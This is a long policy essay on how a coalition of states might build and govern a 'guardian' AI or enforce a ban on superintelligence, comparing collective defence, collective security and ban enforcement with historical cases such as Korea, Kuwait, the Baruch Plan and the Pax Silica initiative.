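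Another difficulty, besides money, is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves without it, or that Britain or France would extend nuclear protection to them. He considers a separate project very much a second best, useful mainly because the possibility of one gives allies some leverage in Washington. Forethought calls a similar idea an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker, and lists it among the threats allies could make.

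A middle-power project would make a poor guardian because it could not stop the United States or China from building whatever AI they liked. Middle powers may be more useful as a bloc inside a larger coalition, or as inspectors whom both great powers trust. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals with about $10 million in funding, lists independent testing and verifying agreements among their possible roles.

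### Small or large

A small group can agree faster and has fewer people to vet. Its members may already trust one another with secrets, which matters because American law restricts the sharing of military technology with foreigners. A large group is more legitimate, has more money and leaves fewer outside countries that might build a rival.

Whether a large group can act depends on its voting rule. Under the earlier assumptions, each member has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified use of force, and each leader has a 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses. If the guardian may act when the United States and at least five of the other eight founders agree, leaving aside the separate count of shares, it would fail to act in about 25 per cent of justified cases, compared with 59 per cent when four members must be unanimous. The chance that enough leaders would conspire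 is about 0.2 per cent, close to the 0.16 per cent for the unanimous four.

With twenty founders, and fourteen including the United States needed to agree, the failure rate is still about 25 per cent, mostly because of the American veto. Real members would not refuse independently, and a wider group would probably include more countries that trade with the target. Even so, speed and secrecy are better arguments for a small group.

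Leaks through allies are a serious concern. Belfield's example is Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. But other spies in the project were Americans, so keeping allies out would not have protected it. Belfield thinks strict vetting and guarded sites could reduce the risk from allies to an acceptable level, though they would slow research and make recruiting harder.

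Taiwan is the hardest case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Belfield treats Taiwan as a member. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, hoping this will make China more willing to join, though both could buy shares later. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by their agreement without being a party to it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would give a coalition the inspections it needs from Taiwan without forcing China to recognise Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan would have no vote.

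### The chief rival, in or out

Belfield would keep China out because he thinks frontier AI has too much military value and the risk of theft is too high, although scientific projects such as CERN and the International Space Station have included rivals. He calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. The partnership could still share test results with Beijing and let inspectors in, so that China would have some evidence that nobody was preparing an attack.

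Forethought would let China in as a non-founder, because it assumes Washington would accept nothing more. China could buy voting shares, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on offer, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision, and it would not count towards the founders' two-thirds. In return, it would need approval to train its own largest models. This offer is probably too weak to attract a government with leading AI companies of its own, since China would be paying into an American-led project that it could not restrain.

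Scher and colleagues put China on an executive council with the United States. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto proposals from the council's technical staff. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs are forbidden. Anyone with hardware equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power.

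Their main reason for including China is that a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this reasoning, a coalition that wants to prevent superintelligence must either include everyone who could soon build it or be able to force them to stop.

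MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals join forces when a threat is grave enough. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Spain and Venice fought the Ottomans, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied Britain with Stalin. It accepts that superintelligence is a less clear and less external enemy than an invading army, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat.

The details of these examples are less reassuring. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, two years after the allies' victory at Lepanto. China's Nationalists and Communists fought each other in 1941 while both were at war with Japan. The list also leaves out coalitions that never formed, such as the alliance against Hitler that Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on in the summer of 1939.

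During the Second World War, the United States and Britain sent Stalin tanks and food but kept the atomic bomb from him, and his spies stole its secrets anyway. Rivals can agree to fight a common enemy or ban something without sharing their most dangerous technology. China therefore fits more easily into MIRI's coalition than into Belfield's, because under a halt nobody builds the forbidden system and there are no new weights to share or steal.

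A coalition guardian falls between these cases, because somebody has to build it before it can enforce a ban. If China is inside the coalition, it will want to help build the guardian and to have a veto over its use. The guardian could then never officially act against the United States or China, the two countries most able to break the rules. Scher and colleagues' council has the same problem, which is partly why they rely on each power to watch the other with its own satellites and spies. If China is outside, the guardian is formally free to act against it, but might then have to confront a nuclear-armed state that never accepted its authority.

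One option is to agree on a joint halt first and a joint project later. Scher and colleagues mention a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting their ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the same idea and lists as an advantage that governments could keep limiting a single project as needed. It also notes that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any one signatory. Halting first would also help with a guardian, because the two powers would have some years of inspecting each other before they had to decide who should control it.

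### Open or closed entry

Even a small founding group can let others in later. Intelsat's permanent terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, and many developing countries joined. The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. The Soviet absence did little harm because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so the country had limited use for a global network.

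Open membership helps a guardian more than it helped a satellite company, because every country that joins accepts the ban and opens its data centres, which leaves the guardian fewer places to search. But Belfield's reasons for keeping adversaries out also apply to newcomers, since any of them could pass on what it learnt. A hostile state might also join to obstruct the coalition.

Forethought would admit any government or large company that paid and followed the rules, and rejecting an applicant would take a major decision. This puts the burden on those who want to exclude someone, which should reassure countries that fear being shut out. But newcomers together could buy at most 23 per cent of the shares, on top of their part of those reserved for countries in good standing, and the founders would keep their separate say over major decisions. Under MIRI's draft, any state may join, but new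 seats on the council require the consent of the United States and China.

Both plans let new members join but reserve control for a closed group. This suits countries that mainly want access to AI or protection from it. It offers less to India or Brazil, which might reasonably ask whether their share of control could ever grow. Intelsat eventually addressed that concern through its assembly, in which each country had one vote. A guardian's founders could promise a similar body from the start, with power over the general rules even if not over particular operations.

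### What governments have done

By the start of December 2026 no government had adopted any of these plans. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the Intelsat proposal and related notes, most of the work is unfinished and the group does not plan to continue it for now. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* against events up to May. Most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course. The political ones had mostly failed so far. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed, though some deadlines run to 2027 or 2028.

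The largest existing grouping is Pax Silica, the American initiative behind the November accord on supply chains. VOA reports that Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel were the first countries to join the United States in the initiative, in December 2025. Five of Forethought's nine founders signed the November text. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that officials expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, which would leave only Canada and New Zealand missing. But the signatories also include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Washington seems to have chosen partners for the chips, energy and money they can help supply, and has asked none of them to stop training models.

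Middle powers have acted separately. In October, Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU in a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that Britain did not sign the joint statement, and that it is only a call to action. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the joint statement and the American one, so governments do not yet see the two groups as alternatives.

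The United States and China are still far from setting up the executive council that MIRI proposed. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for 19 November in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Shared tests could one day help inspectors enforce a common limit on training, but the agenda Bessent described did not include such a limit.

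## Choosing between collective defence and collective security

A coalition's members have to decide what should make the guardian act, and against whom. Governments have long used two kinds of pact to settle this question for armies. In a collective defence pact, the members promise to help any member that is attacked from outside. In a collective security pact, they promise to act against any aggressor, including one of themselves. Proposals to halt the race to superintelligence add a third mandate, to stop anyone from building it, even a state that has attacked nobody and signed no agreement.

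### Two kinds of pact

Collective defence and collective security are both ancient ideas. *Collective Security*, by Tsagourias and White, describes the Delphic Amphictyony, a religious association of Greek peoples whose members swore not to destroy any member city and to take revenge on any member that broke the oath. Greek cities also formed ordinary alliances, such as Sparta's Peloponnesian League.

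Two American political scientists, Arnold Wolfers and Inis Claude, drew the modern distinction between collective defence and collective security during the Cold War, when politicians were blurring it. According to Wolfers, quoted in a 1968 U.S. Naval Institute essay, calling an alliance "collective security" made it "more palatable" to Americans, who disliked alliances. Claude stressed that under real collective security nobody knows beforehand who the aggressor or the victim will be, according to peixian's reading notes on his chapter *Collective Security as an Approach to Peace*.

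In *Collective Security*, Andreatta (1996) describes an alliance as states A, B and C agreeing to defend themselves against Y and Z, and collective security as all five agreeing to act against whichever of them attacks another. Because collective security is directed at aggression among its own members, it needs nearly every state to join. Those members may have to fight a friend or rescue a dictator. Andreatta says that if the Security Council had declared the 1989 American invasion of Panama unlawful, Canada should in theory have declared war on the United States.

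The best-known defence pact is in NATO's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949). Under Article 5, the members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each then helps by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. Andreatta thought that no earlier alliance had spelled out the duty to intervene more clearly. But Gallis, in *NATO*, a briefing for the US Congress, points out that Article 5 does not guarantee the use of force. The wording supports this reading, since an ally that sincerely thought non-military aid was enough could send only that and keep its promise. According to CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, all the allies vote on whether an armed attack has taken place, though the treaty describes no vote. A guardian's specification would have to settle what response an attack requires and how to decide whether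 one has taken place, because software needs either a rule to follow or a person to ask.

Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty limits the area that Article 5 covers to the region north of the Tropic of Cancer. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain's allies had no duty to help, because the islands lie far south of that line. In Article 1, members promise not to use force in ways inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, but the treaty has no procedure for enforcing this promise. Andreatta notes that when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus in the 1970s, NATO did not call on its members to stop the aggressor and support the victim.

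Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter is the main text on collective security. Under Article 39, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 lets it cut off trade, transport and communications. Article 42 lets it use force if it thinks those measures have failed or would fail. Under Article 51, a state under attack may defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. None of these articles exempts UN members, but the five permanent members of the Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto a decision against themselves or a friendly state.

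### A ban that binds everyone

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the treaty with an American and Chinese council, would have members deny AI chips to states that refuse to sign, ban imports of their AI services and threaten to arrest researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work. Anyone "credibly moving towards" superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of their hardware. A member leaving the treaty would have to spend a year helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and would still face these measures afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. The team's reason is that a single reckless project anywhere could cancel out everyone else's caution.

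This mandate covers every state, as collective security aims to, but its trigger is different. Andreatta explains that under collective security, the world was to punish Saddam Hussein because he had invaded Kuwait, regardless of the danger he posed to the Persian Gulf. Enforcing a ban means acting on the danger itself. This is closer to the balance of power, the older system in which states arm and ally against whoever is growing too strong. The political scientist Michael Doyle, whom Andreatta quotes, describes that system as directed against "capabilities, not aggression".

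A treaty normally binds only the states that sign it, but the Security Council can go further. Article 2 of the Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members also act in line with its principles where peace requires it, and in January 1992 the Council's members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace. The Council could presumably declare superintelligence a threat too and ban it in every state, if none of the five permanent members vetoed the ban. A coalition of nine has no such power. If it bombed the data centre at the dam, it would be using force against a country that had not attacked anyone or broken a promise.

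The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments handle states that seek forbidden technology. Both countries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built the bomb anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, are a closer parallel. All three have nuclear weapons, and the United States lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed on India and Pakistan for their 1998 tests within about three years. The team's better argument is that a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control the whole chip supply chain and could deny hardware to outsiders. That would reduce the number of cases in which a guardian had to use force.

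### Three incidents

Suppose an outsider fires missiles at a member's power stations. The next year, a different member sends troops into a neighbouring outsider to take a gas field. Meanwhile, the country with the dam has begun training a banned system in its false smelter. The guardian's response depends on its mandate.

| | Collective defence | Collective security | Ban enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
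| An outsider fires missiles at a member | Acts against the outsider | Acts against the outsider | Stays out, unless the missiles threaten its own computers |
| A member invades an outsider | Stays out | Acts against the member | Stays out |
| An outsider secretly trains a banned system | Stays out until someone uses the system to attack a member | Acts against the outsider only if the coalition classes the training as a threat to peace | Acts against the outsider |

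The missile attack is a simple case except under ban enforcement, where the guardian would do nothing while a member's cities lost power. Few governments would help pay for such a guardian. Members will therefore probably demand a promise of defence, even if they founded the coalition only to stop dangerous AI.

The gas field case is harder because the invaded country will probably shoot back, and some of its missiles may land on the invader's own soil. If the specification counts every strike on a member's territory as an attack, a defensive guardian will turn on the victim and protect the invader. In a criticism of NATO's wars, The American Conservative says that allies owe nothing to a member that starts a war. That is the natural reading of a defence pact, but the word "unprovoked" does not appear in Article 5. A guardian's specification should include it, along with a method for working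 out who struck first.

Under collective security the guardian ought to stop the invader, but Andreatta would object that collective security can apply only to states that have endorsed it, and the invaded country never joined. A coalition of nine could still promise to protect outsiders from its own members. But if the invader were the host state, the guardian would have to act against the country that houses most of its computers.

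In the dam case, collective defence would not let the guardian act until the new system attacked somebody, which could be too late if the system is as dangerous as MIRI believes. Officials would be tempted to call the training itself an attack. Collective security would allow earlier action without stretching the meaning of "attack", because a body with the Security Council's powers can act on a "threat to the peace", a term the Charter does not define. Of the three mandates, only enforcing a ban is written for this case.

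### Abyssinia, Korea and Kuwait

Andreatta chose three cases because he considered them the only uncontroversial uses of collective security. In all three, the victim had no working defence treaty with the powers that could have saved it. A guardian run by those powers and limited to collective defence would not have intervened in any of them.

Italy and Ethiopia both belonged to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. When Italy invaded in October 1935, the League found within days that it had broken the rules, and about fifty states restricted trade with it. But the sanctions left out oil, and Britain let Italian troopships through the Suez Canal. Britain and France hoped for Mussolini's help against Hitler, and in December their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer him much of Ethiopia. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions that summer. Haiti's delegate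 had warned during the crisis that "any of us could be somebody's Ethiopia". In this case Britain's navy could have cut off the invading army, but the government chose not to use it, although Sharp (2013) concludes that the dictators' aggression overwhelmed the League.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Security Council since January because Nationalist China still held the Chinese seat, so it could not veto the response. Within two days the Council recommended that members help the South repel the attack, and in July it asked the United States to name a commander. According to White's *The Korean War*, the United States and South Korea supplied 90 per cent of the ground troops and 99 per cent of the air power at the end of 1951. Fifteen other countries supplied the rest.

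Washington had plans to act even without a UN resolution, so its part in the Korean War is weak evidence for collective security. Andreatta suggests a useful test, which is whether at least one state took part that would otherwise have stayed out. Colombia and Ethiopia probably pass. Ethiopia sent soldiers 15 years after the League had failed to protect it.

The system stopped working when a great power became involved. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and stalled further action on Korea for 31 days, according to *Uniting for Peace Resolution of the United Nations*. In October China sent in troops, who numbered 200,000 by late November. The Soviet Union then vetoed a call for them to withdraw. The General Assembly had just given itself the right to recommend action whenever a veto blocked the Council. It named China an aggressor and recommended an arms embargo, but the war ended in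 1953 close to where it had begun.

Collective security worked better in Kuwait. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within days and authorised force in November, with Soviet support and a Chinese abstention. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) gives this success as one of three reasons the idea came back into fashion. However, a large coalition does not prove wide agreement. *The Ethics of Collective Security* (1993) points out that smaller states may join to avoid offending the leading one. Washington cut off aid to Yemen after it voted against the use of force.

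Iraq is also the closest example of an enforced ban. After the war the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors, who destroyed a great deal. Although the inspectors had asked for more time, the United States and Britain invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq was still hiding such weapons. Searchers found no stockpiles. Like a decision to bomb the dam, the invasion depended on the judgement of the states that wanted to act.

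### Why strong aggressors escape

Collective security is difficult partly because it depends on overwhelming force, which is hard to assemble against a strong aggressor. If an aggressor holds a share *s* of the world's military power, matching it takes a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) of the remaining power. That fraction is 11 per cent for an aggressor with a tenth of the world's power and 43 per cent for one with 30 per cent. A two-to-one advantage would take 86 per cent of the remaining power in the second case, and against an aggressor with a third of the world's power it would take every other state. This is why Claude thought the system required several great powers of similar strength, with none dominant.

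A coalition's strength is also an imperfect guide to how well it deters. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) presents a model in which a larger or more capable coalition can deter less, depending on how far one great power dominates it.

Fighting a strong aggressor also risks the general war that the system exists to prevent. *Legality of the Security Council Resolutions of June 25 and 27 1950*, an article written during the Korean War, concluded that UN enforcement is, for practical purposes, a war. When China launched its offensive, President Truman openly considered using nuclear weapons.

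The French thinker Raymond Aron argued in *Limits to the Powers of the United Nations* (1954) that the veto, usually blamed for the failures of collective security, is only a symptom, since no legal text can change how states behave. The Abyssinian crisis supports his view, because Mussolini was protected by the British and French governments' wish to keep Italy friendly rather than by a veto. Kissinger argues in *Diplomacy* that an alliance creates a precise duty in advance, while collective security leaves its members to interpret each crisis as it comes, so their response depends on "the mood of the moment". He thought collective security worked only among states with nearly identical views, and American Foreign Relations' *Dilemmas of collective security* adds that such states would hardly need it.

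### A guardian that needs no troops

The founders of the UN wanted forces that were always available. Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements making troops available to the Security Council, and under Article 45 they were to keep air force units ready for immediate use. Members never signed the agreements. American and Soviet officers argued over the force in the UN's Military Staff Committee, and Geib finds that national sovereignty was at the core of both countries' attitudes. A guardian would be something like the force the founders wanted.

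A guardian AI would remove several of the old obstacles to collective security. No parliament would have to send soldiers to a distant country, and members could not promise help and then send only token aid. The guardian might also act faster. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, its troops took Seoul in three days, a week before the first large battle with American forces. A guardian might disable an army's fuel supply and communications within hours.

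Yet collective security sometimes fails for reasons that have little to do with a lack of troops. Britain could have closed the Suez Canal to Italy with few soldiers and no vote in the League of Nations, but it left the canal open because it did not want to fight Italy or lose it as a partner. Members with a veto over the guardian could protect their friends in the same way. A target with nuclear weapons would also surely threaten to retaliate against the members' cities. The guardian would escape that threat only if it could disarm the target, which would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

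One remedy would be to write the response into the specification, so that the guardian acted against any aggressor without a vote. Andreatta calls this system, in which every violation sets off the same response, maximalist. He thinks it unrealistic and even counterproductive, and a guardian would make the danger worse by removing the delays that let governments reconsider. A border skirmish between two nuclear powers could bring the guardian into a war that every member wanted to avoid. Members would also ask for exceptions. In 1926 Germany wanted to join the League without any duty to fight the Soviet Union. Andreatta says the League's leading powers refused, fearing that other states would ask for the same exemption. But the powers that had signed the Locarno treaties with Germany had already conceded that each state could take its own military situation into account.

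A guardian would therefore probably make collective security much more effective against weak aggressors and only slightly more effective against strong ones. It would also remove a check on interventions, because a government that thought one unjust could no longer refuse by keeping its soldiers at home and could only vote against it.

### The view from outside

An outsider that has no plans to attack a member can accept collective defence more easily than collective security, because it needs to trust only the coalition's definition of an attack. But the pact doesn't protect it from the members, who may behave more aggressively when a guardian protects them.

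Collective security offers outsiders the most in principle, since it would protect them even from members, but they would have good reason to doubt it. Andreatta does not count Russia's "peacekeeping" in Georgia and Tajikistan as collective security, because Moscow would never have accepted Tajik peacekeepers in Chechnya. An outsider could similarly ask whether the coalition would let the guardian act against a member on an outsider's complaint. If it would not, the coalition is claiming a right to police other states' wars while denying anyone the right to police its own.

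Ban enforcement is intrusive because the guardian must search countries that have harmed no one. But it interferes least in ordinary disputes, and it would protect outsiders too if superintelligence is as lethal as MIRI expects. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan would offer countries that join access to supervised computing and help with costs. Its leading members would also accept the same ban as everyone else, an advantage that a coalition guardian lacks.

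For a coalition that mainly wants to prevent dangerous AI, the most defensible choice is probably to ban such AI and defend only members who did not strike first. Honest members lose almost nothing from this exception, and outsiders can check whether it is in the specification. Policing every war in the world would give the guardian the most power and depend on the promise that outsiders are least likely to believe.

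### When a defensive mandate widens

Even a narrow mandate can grow, and the easiest thing to watch is the wording of its trigger. A coalition that replaces "armed attack", an event that has happened, with "threat", somebody's forecast, has moved most of the way from defence to preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

The aim of an intervention can change even when its trigger does not. In June 1950 the Security Council recommended repelling the North Korean attack and restoring peace in the area. On 7 October, with the North's army in retreat, the General Assembly recommended a unified and democratic government for all of Korea. American-led troops took the northern capital 12 days later, and China entered the war within a week. In Libya in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO's campaign ended only after rebels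 had killed the country's ruler. The American Conservative complains that Libya had nothing to do with the alliance and that members went along to avoid a split.

A guardian could also widen its reach without firing a weapon, for instance by placing dormant software in the power grids of countries that have done nothing hostile, ready for a future attack. Outsiders who found the software would have trouble telling whether it was meant for defence.

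Another sign is a change in who may alter the rules. Under the MIRI team's plan, the treaty's technical body could immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters and research when delay would be dangerous. The changes would last 30 days unless the council objected. That power is sensible for a ban on a fast-moving technology, but over a defensive specification it would let officials change what counts as an attack during a crisis.

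Regular reporting to the Security Council is weaker reassurance than it looks. NATO's members must report any action under Article 5 to the Council immediately and end it when the Council has restored peace. The United States sent the Council 59 reports during the Korean War, but White judges that the Council had stopped giving the operation meaningful direction by 7 July 1950, less than two weeks after the invasion.

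## Reading how outsiders will respond

Outsiders will judge the guardian by its mandate and by what else it could do if the members changed their minds. Most excluded governments would therefore have grounds to call the arrangement hegemony, meaning the dominance of one state or group over the rest. But governments do not always resist hegemony. Many lived fairly comfortably with American dominance after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and scholars disagree about why.

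### Why states resist a stronger power, or don't

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against power. No world government protects them, so each has to worry about what a stronger state could do, whatever that state intends today. A state can balance by arming itself or finding allies. This is the bleakest theory for a coalition guardian. If it is right, outsiders that could build their own AI would do so, a more capable guardian would provoke more resistance, and reassurances would make little difference.

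Power alone does not explain why the countries of Western Europe allied with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union after 1945. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), based mainly on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, Waltz's former student Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats. How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. A guardian would have great power and ability to attack, and distance would hardly matter, because software reaches a faraway country as fast as a neighbour. Seeming less aggressive is then the only way the coalition can look less threatening without weakening the guardian. If Walt is right, outsiders will watch how the coalition behaves, and wrecking one harmless data centre could turn many of them against it.

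William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that other states were not balancing against the United States because its lead was too large for any likely alliance to overcome, and because a country such as China or Russia would alarm its own neighbours long before it could challenge Washington.

Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders need at least half as much AI computing as the guardian's coalition to build a system that could stand up to it. If the coalition has 60 per cent of the world's computing, resistance can work only if outsiders with three-quarters of the remaining 40 per cent cooperate. If the coalition has more than two-thirds, no combination of outsiders is enough. Resistance would then collapse instead of fading gradually, since few governments will fund a hopeless effort. The most dangerous period would be the approach to that point, while outsiders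 could still hope to stop the coalition. An outsider with nuclear weapons or a vital mineral could still hurt the coalition without matching its AI, so the real threshold would be less sharp than in this example.

History gives Waltz less support than one might expect. Wohlforth and several colleagues examined eight international systems over more than two thousand years in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007) and found no general tendency towards balance. By 221 BC, for example, the Chinese state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals, whose alliances against it kept falling apart.

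David Lake offers the most hopeful theory for the coalition. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) he describes a bargain in which a dominant state provides order and weaker states accept some of its commands as legitimate, but only while it restrains itself. As evidence, he shows that countries more closely tied to the United States spent less of their income on defence and more often joined American-led wars. The lower defence spending is weak evidence of legitimacy, because a country that was simply enjoying free protection would also spend less. Lake's theory predicts that outsiders will obey a guardian that protects them and keeps to its limits. But most of the countries that fit it well are American allies, which would probably be members of the coalition rather than outsiders.

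The theories conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different outsiders. Waltz was writing mainly about great powers, and Lake about countries that could not protect themselves. So China may resist a guardian that Chile accepts. The harder disagreement is over whether the coalition's good behaviour would change China's response at all.

### What an outsider can do short of war

An outsider has at least six options besides attack, and it can pursue several of them at once.

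| Response | How it would show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The country opens its data centres to inspectors and accepts the limit on training | It wants chips, or hopes to obstruct the coalition from inside |
| Free-riding | It pays nothing, builds no advanced AI and does not protest | It is hiding a project |
| Espionage | Break-ins at laboratories, approaches to staff, a new model oddly similar to the coalition's | Criminals or rival companies are stealing secrets |
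| Building a rival coalition | Several outsiders pool chips, train models together or promise to defend one another | They want trade or prestige |
| Racing | Stockpiles of chips, new power plants, scientists who stop publishing | A commercial boom in AI |
| Withholding supplies | New export bans or licences for minerals and machinery | An unrelated trade dispute |

Free-riding should worry the coalition least. The guardian's protection does not shrink when another country benefits from it, and a country that trains no dangerous AI is doing what the coalition wants. But the government with the false smelter would also look like a contented free-rider until someone measured the heat from its roof.

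A spy can steal the guardian's weights, but can also tell his government that the guardian has no plans against it. If the coalition hid everything, outsiders would have to guess, and Waltz would expect them to assume the worst.

A halt in published research can be a sign of racing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. A guardian could draw similar conclusions about AI laboratories much faster, though companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

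Some responses are milder still. Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) described how states use diplomacy, trade and access to territory to obstruct a stronger power without arming against it, as when Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil in 2003. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied that year that ordinary bargaining and domestic politics explain such cases just as well. Their objection could keep a coalition from seeing hostility in every refusal.

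### The Baruch Plan

The nearest historical test of an outsider's response came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In March, advisers to the State Department proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

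Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. Soviet officials also complained that the authority would interfere in their economy and that its majority would follow Washington. The commission's majority did follow Washington at the end of December, when it approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

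The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan supports Waltz less strongly than it first appears. The Soviet Union refused even though it would have had a seat on the authority, which is more than a coalition guardian offers an outsider. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor a few days before the vote. He would probably have rejected any terms that stopped that work. The United States also made agreement harder by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, in the middle of the talks. Baruch would not compromise on the veto, though Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original proposal, thought that fight unnecessary.

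A guardian would face the same problem with the order of the steps. The coalition would ask other states to stop building advanced AI while it kept its own, just as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's plan had the opposite flaw, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

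A vote in favour was a poor sign of what a government would do. Britain supported the plan in December 1946 and secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, after Congress had cut it off from American research. The Soviet Union raced to build a bomb and spied at the same time, and American intelligence misjudged its progress. The CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came in August 1949.

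### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Pax Silica is a much weaker arrangement than a guardian, since it concerns supply chains and puts no one at risk of losing a data centre. Outsiders would therefore probably react more strongly to a guardian, but reactions to Pax Silica are still the best recent evidence of what governments do when Washington organises a coalition around AI.

The Pax Silica declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, doesn't name China and refers instead to protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". It also promises trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to software. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, says it will "outcompete coercive systems without becoming them", according to New India Abroad. Seven governments signed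 in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. The European Union joined on 25 June, hoping for "new opportunities for European business", according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Joining Pax Silica committed countries to little, because its declaration is not binding. But some members had recently objected to American policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American rule of January 2025 on chip exports, sorted countries into tiers. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, and by June 2026 all three countries were members of Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica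 consortium's AI footprint* (2026). American power had not shrunk in the meantime, but the terms had improved, which fits Walt and Lake better than Waltz. Fear of missing out on chips may explain their decision to join just as well.

In August Reuters saw a State Department draft letter telling 35 partner governments that they could not also belong to initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own". Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The letter did not mention China, but China's embassy replied that such actions would only stifle progress in AI. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* noted in September that Washington had not sent the letter and might still change it.

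Kazakhstan signed the American declaration in June and the founding agreement of China's new AI organisation three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) explains that it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules, and found no other government in both groups as of October. Four days after Reuters published its report, Kazakh and Chinese scientists agreed to build an AI platform for research together. Uzbekistan had signed only the Chinese agreement, but an aide to its president said that American companies had the best chips and models, that Chinese models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both", according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

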